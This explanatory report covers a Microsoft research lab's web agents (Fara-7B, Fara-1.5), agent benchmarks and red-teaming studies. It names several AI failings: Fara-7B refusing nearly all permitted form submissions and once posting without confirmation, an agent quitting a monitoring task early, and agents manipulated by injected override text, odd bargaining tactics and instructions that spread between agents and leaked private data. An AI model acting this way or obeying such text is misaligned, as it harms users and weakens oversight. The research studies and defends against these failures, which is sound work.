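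FaraGen produced 145,603 accepted attempts, totaling about a million steps, across 70,117 websites. Awadallah and colleagues estimated the cost at roughly $1 per attempt, which suggests the dataset cost around $150,000, or more if that figure excludes failed attempts.

### From screenshots to clicks

WebSurfer had relied on the accessibility tree, a description of a page's buttons, links and text that browsers provide for tools such as screen readers. Software drew a numbered box around each element in the screenshot, and the model gave the number of the element to click. But many websites have incomplete or misleading accessibility trees. Fara-7B uses only the screenshot and a little browser information, such as the page's address, and gives coordinates for each click. To create Fara-7B's training examples, the team replaced each numbered element with the coordinates of its center.

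At each step t, the model predicts

P(rₜ, aₜ | q, o₀, r₀, a₀, …, oₜ)

Here q is the user's request, o is what the model sees, r is a short written thought, and a is an action such as clicking, typing, scrolling or opening an address. The model writes the thought, then the action. The browser carries out the action, and the model gets a new screenshot. A screenshot can take up thousands of tokens, so the model keeps only the three most recent, along with all its earlier thoughts and actions. It can use a special action to write down a price from one page that it will need while looking at another.

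*Fara-1.5* (Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) includes a complete run by a later version that works in much the same way. The task was to reserve a room at the Legoland Hotel in Carlsbad, California, through the travel site Orbitz, from 30 October to 2 November, or to report that none was available. The model opened the site, clicked at (206, 221) to select the search box, typed the hotel's name and picked a suggestion. It then opened the calendar, clicked the arrow four times to reach October and selected both dates. After searching, it filtered the results by the hotel's name, found "We are sold out" on the screen and reported that no room was available. The run took 16 actions.

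The team built Fara-7B from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model from Alibaba that processes images and text. They trained it on 1.8 million examples, counting each step of an attempt separately. Some examples taught related skills, such as finding a button from a description, answering questions about a screen or refusing a harmful request. The team used only imitation, without reinforcement learning. Fara-7B has no Orchestrator, but it learned skills such as getting out of a loop from WebSurfer's responses to the Orchestrator's instructions.

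### When Fara-7B stops

The team trained Fara-7B to stop at "critical points", where it would need the user's permission to complete a transaction with personal data, write to somebody on the user's behalf, or do something hard to reverse. If asked to book a flight, for example, it should find the flight and then hand control back to the user before paying.

On imitation websites, Fara-7B stopped in time in 19 of 23 tasks. In two of the other four it only marked an email as read, in one it liked a post as the user had asked, and in one it published a post without confirmation. It avoided harm in 9 of 13 attacks from Magentic-UI's tests, and the browser's restrictions blocked it in the other four. It refused 94.2 percent of the harmful requests in AgentHarm-Chat, a public test, compared with 84.6 percent for OpenAI's computer-use-preview.

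These are small tests. Awadallah and colleagues warned that a person should always watch the model, that users should not give it passwords, and that hostile text on a website might mislead it. They also had no training data for actions beyond a critical point, so the model might behave unpredictably once a user told it to go ahead. Yash Lara, one of the researchers, told VentureBeat that the model was not ready for production use.

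### Accuracy and cost in 2025

The table compares Fara-7B with three other agents in autumn 2025. Online-Mind2Web has 300 tasks on 136 popular websites. WebTailBench is the lab's own set of 609 tasks, including job applications, property searches and purchases of several items. GPT-5 used screenshots with numbered boxes.

| Agent | WebVoyager | Online-Mind2Web | WebTailBench | Cost per WebVoyager task |
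|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 90.6% | 57.7% | 60.4% | $0.316 |
| OpenAI computer-use-preview | 70.9% | 42.9% | 25.7% | $0.913 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 66.4% | 31.3% | 19.5% | $0.082 |
| Fara-7B | 73.5% | 34.1% | 38.4% | $0.025 |

Fara-7B is much cheaper than GPT-5, even counting failed attempts. Each completed WebVoyager task costs about 3.4 cents with Fara-7B ($0.025 / 0.735) and about 35 cents with GPT-5. This is largely because Fara-7B has a low price per token and produces only about 1,100 output tokens per task, compared with 13,000 for GPT-5. UI-TARS, which has the same price per token as Fara-7B and started from the same Alibaba model, took more than twice as many actions.

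The accuracy results are less clear. Fara-7B beat OpenAI's specialized model by almost 13 points on WebTailBench, the lab's own benchmark, and by fewer than 3 on WebVoyager, but lost to it by almost 9 on Online-Mind2Web. The lab had designed WebTailBench around the kinds of task that FaraGen produced, and scored it with the same automatic judges that had selected the training data. The outside benchmarks are therefore better evidence, though the WebTailBench result may still be right.

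Automatic judges also gave Fara-7B and the other models higher scores than human graders did. When Browserbase, a company that hosts browsers for agents, had people check Fara-7B's work on WebVoyager, a benchmark of fairly simple tasks, the model's accuracy was 62 percent.

### Fara-1.5: a new teacher and practice websites

Seven months later, the lab released Fara-1.5 in three sizes, with 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters. Awadallah and colleagues also stopped using a team of agents to produce training data. Instead, a single "teacher" agent running OpenAI's GPT-5.4 solved the tasks, using nearly the same actions that the small models would later have to choose from. The change raised the teacher's success rate on Online-Mind2Web from 67 to 83 percent.

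The team changed the model and the design together, so the 16 points don't show that one agent is better than several. But GPT-5.4 evidently didn't need an Orchestrator to do well, which fits AutoGen's early finding that dividing the work helped a weak model more than a strong one. The new design also needs less work when a better model comes out. Some of the lab's research on coordinating agents had made up for weaknesses that OpenAI's later models didn't have, so in this case an advocate of scaling would have been right to wait for better models.

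Even a very strong model can't safely practice some tasks on the live web, such as sending emails or buying plane tickets thousands of times to produce training data. The lab therefore also built six imitation websites, for email, calendars, streaming, machine learning experiments, marketplaces and scheduling. People first recorded themselves using the kind of site the lab wanted to copy. A coding agent then wrote a working copy with its own database, and people tested it and requested corrections, usually for three to five rounds.

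Imitation websites also make results easier to check. If the task is to decline one meeting invitation, a program can compare the site's database before and after and list every row that changed. A language model then only has to decide whether the intended change was made and whether anything else changed. The team says this is more reliable than judging from screenshots.

To test whether such practice carries over to real websites, the team copied four of them, including Apple's and GitHub's. A 9-billion-parameter model trained on unrelated sites completed 73.4 percent of tasks on the four real sites, and 83.4 percent after further training on the copies. Some of the gain may come from having more training data, but the result is still encouraging because the copies had different layouts from the real sites and no advertisements.

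### Asking the user before going ahead

At a critical point, Fara-7B could only stop, but Fara-1.5 can ask the user a question and then continue. The training data covers the eight possible combinations of answers to three yes-or-no questions: whether the user has permitted the final action, given all the details of the task, and supplied the necessary personal data. If all three answers are yes, the model should complete the task without asking. Otherwise it should ask only for what is missing.

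In one training example, a user wants to submit a colleague's performance review and has already given permission. The form requires a comment on what the colleague could do better, which the user has not supplied. The agent asks for the comment instead of inventing one, enters the reply word for word and submits the form without asking for permission again. A second language model simulated the user in such exchanges. On live websites, a filter ended the attempt if an answer might lead the agent to create an account, pay or send a message.

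Fara-7B had been too cautious. Even when users had given permission and all the information a form required, it refused nearly every time and completed none of the forms in the test. A model trained on the new examples completed about 80 percent of them.

Fara-1.5 stopped at critical points about as reliably as Fara-7B had. It also refused all 111 harmful tasks in the lab's own test, while Fara-7B refused 81.9 percent. But the team had trained Fara-1.5 on reworded versions of those tasks, so the result is weak evidence that it would refuse other kinds of harmful requests.

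### Where the results stand in 2026

The table shows success rates from spring 2026. The lab had updated 270 WebTailBench tasks and changed the benchmark's scoring, so the WebTailBench figures are not comparable with those from 2025.

| Model | WebVoyager | Online-Mind2Web | WebTailBench v1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fara-7B | 73.5% | 34.1% | 24.1% |
| Fara-1.5, 4 billion parameters | 80.8% | 57.3% | 27.4% |
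| Fara-1.5, 9 billion | 86.6% | 63.4% | 32.3% |
| Fara-1.5, 27 billion | 89.3% | 72.3% | 40.2% |
| GPT-5.4 (the teacher) | 93.4% | 83.4% | 57.4% |

By then agents had little room left to improve on WebVoyager, and the teacher scored far higher on Online-Mind2Web than the 57.7 percent GPT-5 had scored a few months earlier. Stronger models than GPT-5.4 have come out since, so the best agents can probably do even better. Fara-1.5's largest model also beat OpenAI's Operator (58.3 percent) and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use (57.3 percent) on Online-Mind2Web, but both of those systems were from 2025.

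Other accounts of Fara-1.5 give somewhat different figures. Maffeo, Muller and Rajeswaran put the 9-billion-parameter model at 56.6 percent on Online-Mind2Web and 84.9 percent on WebVoyager in *Fara1.5*, their summary of a July 2026 conference demonstration. They don't explain the difference, but they may have written the summary before the model was finished. Even the lower figures are far above Fara-7B's.

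The smallest Fara-1.5 model beat Fara-7B by 23 points on Online-Mind2Web with little more than half the parameters, so size can't explain the progress between the two generations. Better training data probably explains much of it, but the new models also started from Qwen3.5, a newer Alibaba model, and learned from a stronger teacher model. Size clearly helped within the new generation, since the team trained all three models on the same data and the largest scored 15 points higher than the smallest.

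Making the models larger did less to reduce hallucinations, such as stating something that the page contradicted. In an automated analysis of errors on Online-Mind2Web, the prevalence of hallucinations was 53.6 percent for the smallest model, 52.2 percent for the largest and 24.7 percent for GPT-5.4. All the models failed more often on longer tasks, and even the teacher completed only 57.4 percent of WebTailBench.

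Many failures are near misses that a hurried user might overlook. When asked for five early-applicant listings for chemistry research jobs in Madison, Wisconsin, the 9-billion-parameter model searched LinkedIn correctly and returned five, but one of the jobs was in the town of Verona instead. For such cases, the benchmark scores the process and the outcome separately. This run passed on process, with 94 percent of the points, but failed on outcome.

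The lab did not need many chips for this work. Training the 9-billion-parameter model took about four days on 32 Nvidia B200 chips, or roughly 3,100 chip-hours, and training the largest model took about 7,700. But OpenAI had already trained the teacher, as with Phi-4-reasoning, and this time Alibaba had trained the starting models. The lab's contribution was to transfer a good share of the teacher's ability to a model that anyone can download and run cheaply. There was also some interest inside Microsoft, since the researchers thank six members of the Edge browser team in the paper for "close collaboration" on improving the models.

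## Testing agents: benchmarks, simulated markets and red teaming

On Online-Mind2Web, the largest Fara-1.5 model scored 11 points lower than its teacher, GPT-5.4. A developer can tell from that gap which model is better, but not where the weaker one fails or whether it would fail the same way if run again. Other researchers at AI Frontiers designed tests to find out where and how consistently models fail, first for single models and later for agents that shop, wait or bargain for someone.

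### Eureka: breaking down a score

By 2024 several models scored above 85 percent on popular benchmarks such as MMLU and GSM8K, and a new model often beat an old one by only a point or two. In *Eureka*, Balachandran, Chen and colleagues (2024) therefore picked eight benchmarks on which about half or more of the models scored below 80 percent under at least one important condition. They tested 12 models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, and reported results by skill and condition instead of ranking the models by a single score.

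No model was best at everything, and some weaknesses appeared only in this breakdown. The researchers gave models tasks such as finding a way through a maze, presented as a picture, a text description, or both. Most models did better with the text than the picture, and only GPT-4o consistently gained from having both. Models that seemed equally good at finding one fact in a long document all did worse on longer documents when they had to reason about what they read.

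The team also ran each model three times on identical prompts, with the settings that should make its output most predictable. Gemini 1.5 Pro's answers differed between runs on 26 percent of a sample from MMMU, a set of university-level questions with images. Its score in each subject changed by only a few percent, because the correct answers it gained and lost between runs largely canceled out. Llama 3 70B was almost perfectly consistent.

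Updates cause a similar problem. If a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly and its successor answers 75, the successor may have gained 15 answers and lost 10, and a product that depended on those 10 will break. Balachandran and colleagues found several cases in the Claude, GPT and Llama families in which more than 10 percent of results got worse after an update. All 12 models they tested are now out of date, but developers can run the same checks on new ones.

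### More computation for each answer

Developers can also improve results by using more computation on each answer, for example by letting a model write longer reasoning or try several times. In early 2025, most of the evidence for this kind of scaling came from mathematics. *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (2025) covers nine models, some trained for long reasoning and some not, on a wider range of tasks. Step-by-step work could help on all of the tasks, but much more on some than on others, and the gains shrank as problems got harder.

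A simple calculation suggests one reason. Suppose a model makes k independent attempts, each with a probability p of success, and a perfect checker picks out a correct answer if there is one. The chance of success is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Five attempts raise a model's chance of solving a problem to 97 percent if it succeeds half the time on a single attempt, but to only 10 percent if it succeeds 2 percent of the time. Extra attempts therefore do little for problems far beyond a model's ability. These figures assume a perfect checker, and real checkers make mistakes.

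### Magentic Marketplace: a market run by agents

Most shopping agents deal with websites built for people. If businesses have agents too, a customer's agent can ask them about a menu or a service that the website doesn't describe. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market to study what happens when agents act for both sides. The customer's agent searches for businesses and writes to some of them. The businesses' agents reply with information or an offer that lists items and prices, and the customer's agent pays for the offer it accepts.

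The main experiments had 100 fictional customers and 300 fictional businesses, which were either Mexican restaurants or building contractors. Each customer wanted one to three items and one or two extras. One customer, Alice Babel, wanted a crispy flautas plate at a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. Her agent started with her request and the average price, but had to find out which restaurants met all the conditions.

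The researchers measured how well customers did by their welfare, the sum of each customer's utility:

utility = V × F − P

P is the price paid. F is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 otherwise. V is what a satisfactory purchase is worth to the customer, which the team set at twice the average price. If a flautas plate costs 11 dollars on average, V is 22. Alice gains 12 dollars from a suitable restaurant that charges 10, but loses 9 if her agent pays 9 dollars to one without live music.

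For comparison, the team calculated the best possible result and the results of three simple rules. The first was to pick at random among businesses with the right items, the second was to pick the cheapest such business without checking the extras, and the third was to pick at random among businesses with both the right items and extras. The models came from OpenAI (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and the open GPT-OSS-20b), Anthropic (Sonnet 4 and 4.5), Google (Gemini 2.5 Flash) and Alibaba (two small Qwen3 models).

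With an ordinary keyword search, the commercial models beat the first two rules. When the team gave each agent the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. They were evidently good at asking questions and comparing a few suitable businesses, but fell much further short when they had to find those businesses themselves. Qwen3-14b did badly in both setups. It sometimes stopped before paying, or bought things for no clear reason.

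### Too many options and the first offer

More choice made the agents' purchases worse. When the search returned 100 businesses instead of 3, customer welfare in the restaurant market fell by 4.3 percent with GPT-4o, 44 percent with GPT-5 and 65.4 percent with Sonnet 4. The team ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, so it might do better with more. Most models contacted only a small fraction of the businesses they found. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them, but this didn't improve its results. Bansal and colleagues suspect that unsuitable businesses fill an agent's memory with irrelevant messages and make a poor offer more likely to arrive first.

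Every model strongly preferred the first offer. The agents accepted it 60 to 100 percent of the time and rarely chose the third. The abstract puts the advantage of answering first at 10 to 30 times, but the least biased result was smaller. When choosing contractors, GPT-4.1 accepted the first offer 60 percent of the time and the third 13.3 percent, a factor of 4.5. If real agents behaved like this, businesses would earn more by answering faster than by offering better food or lower prices.

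How much the habit harms customers is less clear. A related test of whether agents prefer businesses at the top of a list used three identical businesses. If the offers in this test were equally good, an agent lost nothing by taking the first and saved time. The fall in welfare with 100 search results is better evidence of harm, though the first-offer habit is only one possible cause.

### Manipulation, and the limits of a simulated market

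The team also let some businesses describe themselves dishonestly, either with everyday false advertising or with text meant to override the instructions of the customer's agent. Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most attempts, although Gemini had some trouble with the strongest. GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20b and the smaller Qwen3 model were much easier to manipulate, and in some tests all their payments went to the dishonest business.

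Neither the agents nor the market adapts to earlier results, so a dishonest restaurant never gets a bad review and a customer's agent never learns from a bad purchase. In a real market, customers and businesses would probably both adapt, and the harm could shrink as reputations form or grow as businesses learn what works. The simulated customers also know exactly what they want and get no value from a meal that meets all but one condition, whereas a real customer might be happy without the live music.

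No people took part as buyers, so the experiments can't establish whether agents shop better or worse than the people they would replace. Small changes in the market's rules also noticeably changed the results, so the percentages describe only these models in this market. They are most useful for finding weaknesses to look for elsewhere and for comparing market rules before a company tries them on customers.

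### SentinelBench: agents that have to wait

Some tasks, such as telling a user when a stock reaches 500 dollars, require an agent to wait for a long time. *Tell me when* describes SentinelStep, a method for these tasks that Microsoft Research built into Magentic-UI. The agent checks for the event at intervals that it adjusts to the task, and manages its memory so that it stays on task during a long wait. In June 2026 the lab followed this with a benchmark for such tasks.

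An agent that checks at regular intervals has to trade cost against speed. If it watches for T seconds and checks every s seconds, it makes

checks ≈ T / s, average delay ≈ s / 2

Over 40 minutes, checking every 10 seconds takes 240 checks and finds the event an average of 5 seconds after it happens. Checking every 5 minutes takes 8 checks, but the average delay is two and a half minutes.

In *SentinelBench*, Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues (2026) set 100 tasks on ten imitation websites, including ones for email, stock trading and job listings. A program played back a schedule of events on each site over ten minutes. In 38 tasks the agent only had to notice an event and report it. In 42 it also had to do something, such as apply for a job that mentioned a certain skill or open messages to look for an attachment. In the other 20 the event never happened, so the agent had to wait until the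 end.

The team gave each model one of two tools. "Sleep" pauses the agent for a set time, and the model then checks the page again. "Wait for" takes a description of the event. A small program then compares the page's text with an earlier copy every second and queries the model only when new text appears. The costs below use prices from May 2026.

| Model and tool | All tasks | Report only | Act as well | No event | Median cost |
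|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, wait for | 75% | 92% | 50% | 95% | $0.23 |
| GPT-5.4, sleep | 68% | 76% | 60% | 70% | $1.17 |
| GPT-4o, wait for | 48% | 63% | 12% | 95% | $0.13 |
| GPT-4o, sleep | 46% | 53% | 14% | 100% | $0.29 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, wait for | 48% | 50% | 24% | 95% | $0.01 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, sleep | 49% | 39% | 36% | 95% | $0.02 |

The overall score overstates how well weak agents perform, because an agent that never reports anything passes all 20 tasks in which no event occurs. GPT-4o with the sleep tool completed only about a third of the other 80 tasks. With the same tool, GPT-5.4 sometimes stopped early and reported that nothing had happened yet, although the user had asked it to keep watching.

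Maldaner and colleagues saw little downside to the "wait for" tool, since it was much cheaper than sleep and overall about as accurate or better. But all three models did better with sleep on tasks that required action, probably because "wait for" watches the current page, while many of these tasks required the agent to find information on other pages. The groups are small, and GPT-5.4's ten-point difference comes from four tasks.

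The tool mattered more when the team stretched the tasks to as long as 40 minutes. GPT-5.4 then completed 69 tasks at a median cost of $0.48 with "wait for", compared with 56 at $4.65 with sleep, and one sleep run cost $31. A short program cut the median cost by about nine-tenths with no change to the model. An AI model wrote most of the benchmark's schedule of events and the researchers chose the target times at random, so the saving in real use will depend on how often pages change.

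### Training small models to negotiate

In both the market and the monitoring tasks, the lab mainly tested models without training them further. In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to correct a weakness through training. Microsoft Research first described the study in an article on 15 July 2026 and published it in full in August. The researchers argue that the qualities of a good assistant can make a model bad at representing its user. A model trained to be open and agreeable may reveal the highest price its user would pay without being asked, or give in as soon as the other side objects.

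They used reinforcement learning on a model with 4 billion parameters, Qwen3-4B, in six tasks. In Deal or No Deal and CaSiNo, two agents divide a set of items that each values differently. In Job Interview they agree on pay, days off and other terms. Craigslist and Marketplace are about a single price, and in Calendar the agents choose a time for a meeting. The model received a reward only at the end, based on the agreement. For a buyer in Marketplace, the reward was

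(buyer's limit − agreed price) / (buyer's limit − seller's limit)

If the buyer would pay up to 100 dollars and the seller would accept 60, an agent that buys at 70 scores 30 / 40 = 0.75. An agent that agrees to pay 100 scores zero, even though it completes the purchase.

In the tasks with several items or terms, how much an agent can reasonably get depends on how far the two sides' wishes conflict. The reward therefore compares the agent's share of its maximum score, z, with the share m that it would get in a fair and efficient agreement:

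r = [σ((z − m)/0.2) − σ(−m/0.2)] / [σ((1 − m)/0.2) − σ(−m/0.2)]

As before, σ gives a number between 0 and 1. It rises most steeply around zero, so the reward is most sensitive to small changes near the fair agreement. A score of 0.6 gets a reward of 0.64 if a fair agreement would have scored 0.5, but only 0.35 if it would have scored 0.8.

The table gives average results on a scale from 0 to 1. The trained column combines six models, each trained on the task in its row.

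| Task | Qwen3-4B | After training | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deal or No Deal | 0.583 | 0.656 | 0.663 | 0.665 |
| CaSiNo | 0.476 | 0.503 | 0.488 | 0.559 |
| Craigslist | 0.318 | 0.583 | 0.577 | 0.746 |
| Job Interview | 0.479 | 0.594 | 0.579 | 0.590 |
| Calendar | 0.301 | 0.540 | 0.643 | 0.702 |
| Marketplace | 0.174 | 0.838 | 0.727 | 0.985 |
| Average | 0.389 | 0.619 | 0.613 | 0.708 |

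After training, a very small model matched GPT-5.2 on average. The researchers then trained a single model on one task after another, in an order based on which tasks had helped with which others, and it scored 0.627 across all six tasks. Skills carried over best between tasks with a similar structure. Much of the improvement was in simple bargaining. As a buyer, the trained model opened below its target price in 78 percent of cases, up from 3 percent before training. Nearly half of the average gain came from Marketplace.

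The paper's abstract compares the small model with GPT-4.1, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 but omits GPT-5.5, which is well ahead on average. An advocate of scaling could point to that lead, but a company that needs a cheap negotiator for a particular task could still reasonably prefer the small model.

The social benefit depends on the task. When two agents divide items that they value differently, better negotiators can find trades that help both users. When they bargain over one price, the buyer's gain is the seller's loss, so giving both sides tougher agents produces no overall gain. The reward depends only on the final agreement, so it doesn't discourage an agent from lying to get a better one.

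### Red teaming single agents and a network

An agent that bargains harder isn't necessarily harder to fool. *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents* (Huang, Payne and colleagues, May 2026) tested whether agents could be fooled in a market with one buyer and one seller of coffee beans. The seller valued each bean at 4 dollars and the buyer at 8, so any price in between benefited both. When GPT-5 played both sides for 1,000 rounds, it always agreed on such a price.

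The team then had a program generate about 30,000 unusual tactics for the buyer. The models mostly resisted familiar kinds of pressure, but they sometimes accepted as plausible claims that a person would dismiss at once. As the seller, Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted a loss in 0.2 percent of negotiations, GPT-5 in 0.5 percent and Qwen3-4B in 17.1 percent. Huang and colleagues suspect that safety training mainly covers the tricks that work on people. They recommend generating test cases automatically from a broad range of knowledge, because human testers try only what they can imagine.

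These rates are hard to translate into real losses. Most people who deal with a shopping agent won't try to trick it, so losses would be rarer. But a dishonest buyer who found a tactic that worked could use it repeatedly.

The lab also studied a private platform where more than 100 agents, each representing a person, posted in forums, exchanged messages and traded. Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes four risks that tests of single agents miss. Harmful instructions can spread from one agent to the next. A false accusation can gain support until it looks well founded, and one such accusation drew 299 comments from 42 agents in a test. An attacker can control the sources that a careful agent consults to check a claim. Finally, private information can pass through agents whose owners are unaware of it, which makes the origin of an attack hard to trace.

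In the test of whether instructions would spread between agents, all six agents in the group disclosed private data and passed the message on. The message circulated for over twelve minutes and used more than 100 model calls, which the agents' owners would have had to pay for. Huang and colleagues later wrote that such messages had spread through more than 100 agents, but that is the number of agents on the whole platform, and the original account describes only these six. The case studies are good evidence that such failures can happen, but they don't show how often.

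Some agents defended themselves without being specifically told to. A few began posting warnings, and one wrote a statement about privacy that became popular on the forum. Other agents later used its wording when they refused requests that had worked before. This is encouraging, but the same forum had also spread the false accusation, so a platform can't rely on good habits to prevail.

### What the tests contributed to safety

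The lab's 2024 mission put safety beside capability and efficiency, and its most distinctive contribution here was to test agents together. An agent that behaves well alone may still pass on a harmful message because it came from an agent it trusts. Microsoft Research recommended safeguards at several levels:

- platforms should limit how fast and how far messages spread, isolate suspicious ones and record which agent told what to whom;
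- agents should require a reason before acting, and should not believe a claim just because several others repeat it;
- developers should train models to treat messages from other agents as untrusted;
- people should always have a reliable way to step in.

There is some evidence for the first of these safeguards, since the message that spread through the test group stopped only when the agents reached their limits on actions. The researchers called for controlled benchmarks to measure how well the other safeguards work, and described defense as an open problem. Detailed records would also have a drawback, because they would contain the private messages the safeguards are supposed to protect.

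The experiments also bear on the argument over scale. Stronger models were usually much harder to manipulate, so some of these problems may shrink as models improve. But every model in the simulated market favored the first offer, and the agents on the private platform included versions of GPT-5. Better models alone may not fix failures that depend on how agents share information or on a market's rules.

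The lab released the code for Eureka, Magentic Marketplace and SentinelBench, so researchers elsewhere can run the same tests on newer models, but they can't do this with the private platform, which produced the most worrying results.

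## Was the work used, and does it continue?

AI Frontiers published and released a great deal of work, but less of it reached Microsoft's products, and what did was mostly agent software and small models. Anyone can run the benchmarks the lab released, but Langford was writing about use within Microsoft when he said his research had no path to real use there. In its September notice, Microsoft Research used the word "shipped" for publishing a paper, releasing code or models, and getting work into something the company sells or supports. It applied the word to AutoGen, the Phi models, and AgentInstruct, a method for producing training data.

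### AutoGen and the Agent Framework

AutoGen went further than the group's other work. On 1 October 2025, Microsoft introduced the Agent Framework, an open-source toolkit that combined AutoGen with Semantic Kernel, the company's toolkit for connecting language models to business software. Microsoft (2025) credited Microsoft Research with pioneering AutoGen and wrote that both toolkits had "passionate users" but gaps. AutoGen let developers experiment with ways for agents to work together, while Semantic Kernel was stable and came with content moderation, monitoring and connections to company systems. Developers had asked for both sets of features in one package.

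Version 1.0 followed on 3 April 2026, when Microsoft promised stable interfaces and long-term support. Later that month, Microsoft's *From Local to Production* (2026) presented it together with new agent services in Foundry, the company's platform for running AI models and agents. The framework also lets developers define a task as a fixed graph of steps that saves its progress and can pause for human input. This gives them more control than AutoGen's conversations between agents. Microsoft calls the framework the direct successor to both toolkits, "created by the same teams". AutoGen's ideas therefore reached a supported product, though it is unclear how much of its code did.

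This success led Microsoft to stop developing AutoGen itself. In October 2025 the company said that AutoGen would get bug fixes and security patches but no new features, according to VentureBeat's *Microsoft retires AutoGen and debuts Agent Framework to unify and govern*. By August 2026 AutoGen's README described it as "community managed going forward", which suggests that Microsoft had stepped back further. Development stopped eleven months before the lab moved, so the reorganization can't have been the cause.

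On 18 September 2026, AutoGen had 61,042 stars on GitHub, which hosts its code, and its successor, the Agent Framework, had 13,574, according to Atlan's *What is AutoGen*. Stars are bookmarks, so they measure interest rather than use, and a project keeps them after people stop using it. Most of the gap comes from age. AutoGen had been public for about three years and gained about 1,650 stars a month on average, while the Agent Framework had been public for less than a year and gained about 1,170 a month. Chi Wang and Qingyun Wu, who probably started AutoGen, have run a separate version called AG2 since November 2024.

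### Phi and Fara

In 2024 Microsoft announced Phi Silica, a small model built into Windows on Copilot+ PCs. This is product use, but Phi Silica belongs to the Phi-3 generation, which people across the company developed, so the lab can claim much less credit for it than for Phi-4-reasoning.

Fara-1.5 is clearly the lab's own work. Awadallah and colleagues released the models under the MIT license, which allows almost any use, including commercial, and made the 9-billion-parameter version available on Foundry. They wrote that people in internal user studies had smoother interactions and better control than with Fara-7B. Microsoft's Edge browser team helped improve the models, but there is no public sign that Edge includes them. Offering a model on Foundry is a fairly small commitment, since the platform carries models from many developers.

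| Work | Open release | Known use in Microsoft's products |
|---|---|---|
| AutoGen | Code | Its ways of coordinating agents are in the Agent Framework |
| Phi | Models | Phi Silica in Windows |
| Fara-1.5 | Models | Available on Foundry |
| Dion | Code | None known |

The lab had people whose job was to get research into products. Maya Murad, a principal product manager there, wrote in her Microsoft Research profile that she led partnerships to turn research into "product integrations and proof-of-concept deployments", but she didn't name any products.

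### Whether both accounts of use can be true

Langford's complaint was about his time in Microsoft AI, which lasted two months at most. It doesn't contradict the fact that Microsoft had adopted AutoGen's ideas almost a year earlier, while the lab was still part of Microsoft Research.

Agent software also reaches users more easily than a new way of training models. A developer can install a toolkit the same day, and the Agent Framework works with models from Anthropic, OpenAI and others, however they were trained. The Full Bandwidth Transformer and Dion have to be used during training, so Microsoft AI could adopt them only when it trained a new model. It had little chance to do so that autumn. On 15 October it announced MAI-Base-2, a base model with 2.8 trillion parameters, of which it uses 80 billion per token. A Business Insider story, summarized in 凤凰网's *微软AI负责人：自研模型MAI-Base-2性能超OpenAI同类，算力仅其四分之一*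 (2026), said that the company had recently finished pretraining the model. Microsoft AI must have made the main design decisions well before Langford arrived in early September.

This timing explains why nobody used his methods in the division's main model, but not the more serious part of his complaint, that nobody would seriously consider them for the next one.

### How Microsoft AI trained its first large reasoning model

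Microsoft AI published the technical report *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) in June, three months before AI Frontiers joined the division. It describes a reasoning model built on MAI-Base-1, which has about a trillion parameters and uses 35 billion of them per token. The division pretrained the base model on 30 trillion tokens with about 8,000 Nvidia GB200 chips.

Microsoft AI trained MAI-Base-1 with AdamW, the standard optimizer that Dion was meant to improve on. The division had written its own training software, including the part that divides a model among chips, to work with AdamW, so switching would have taken some engineering. Its results also gave it little reason to switch quickly. On four private tests of how well a model predicts unseen text, MAI-Base-1 did slightly better than Kimi K2, which Moonshot had trained with Muon. The two models learned from different data, so this is a poor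 comparison of optimizers, but it does show that a strong model could be trained with AdamW.

The division's approach also conflicted with the lab's work on synthetic data. Microsoft AI used no text written by language models in pretraining and tried to remove such text from the web pages it collected. It also refused to train its model on the output of other companies' models. The division argued in *Introducing MAI Thinking 1* (2026) that a model that imitates another depends on its teacher's design choices and "struggles to adapt to new situations". Phi-4 had learned mostly from synthetic text, and Phi-4-reasoning and Fara-1.5 from OpenAI's models. The lab's data researchers might therefore have had to change their methods about as much as the New York group, even though Langford described data as the main work of an organization that only scales.

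The rule had limits. According to the model card, Microsoft's *MAI Thinking 1*, training after pretraining included answers written by a model. Microsoft AI also used a small Alibaba model to find near-duplicate documents. Still, the results support Microsoft AI's claim that it could do without an outside teacher model. MAI-Thinking-1 learned to reason through reinforcement learning, without first seeing another model's reasoning, and scored 97.0 percent on the 2025 AIME. Phi-4-reasoning-plus, a much smaller model, had scored 78.0 percent a year earlier.

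The lab's work on agents was a better fit for Microsoft AI, which had invested heavily in practice environments for coding agents, where test programs check the result. The lab's simulated websites for Fara-1.5 do much the same for web tasks. People who can build these environments would be useful to the division whatever it thought of imitation.

### Microsoft AI's own research

The technical report is also the best public evidence on Langford's statement that the division's philosophy was "aggressively not research". It describes a systematic way of testing new ideas. Microsoft AI trains a series of models of increasing size, called a scaling ladder, with and without a proposed change. It does this because the benefits of new methods and datasets "often diminish as the compute budget increases". For the standard design, it fits a scaling law:

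L = A·C^(−α) + E

This is the formula that Xiong and colleagues used, plus a constant E for the part of the loss that no amount of computation removes. The value of a change is then

efficiency gain = cost of reaching the same loss with the standard design / cost with the change

A gain of 1.3 means the standard design would need 30 percent more computation to do as well. If the gain holds at larger sizes, the change becomes part of the standard design for the next round of tests.

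One published example compares two ways to place mixture-of-experts layers. MAI-Base-1 alternates them with ordinary layers. Using them everywhere, along with a part that every token uses, was 1.03 times as efficient in computation but only 0.82 times as efficient in training time, because chips ran that version more slowly. The team kept the alternating design, but an outside researcher who counted only arithmetic operations would have thought the rejected version was better.

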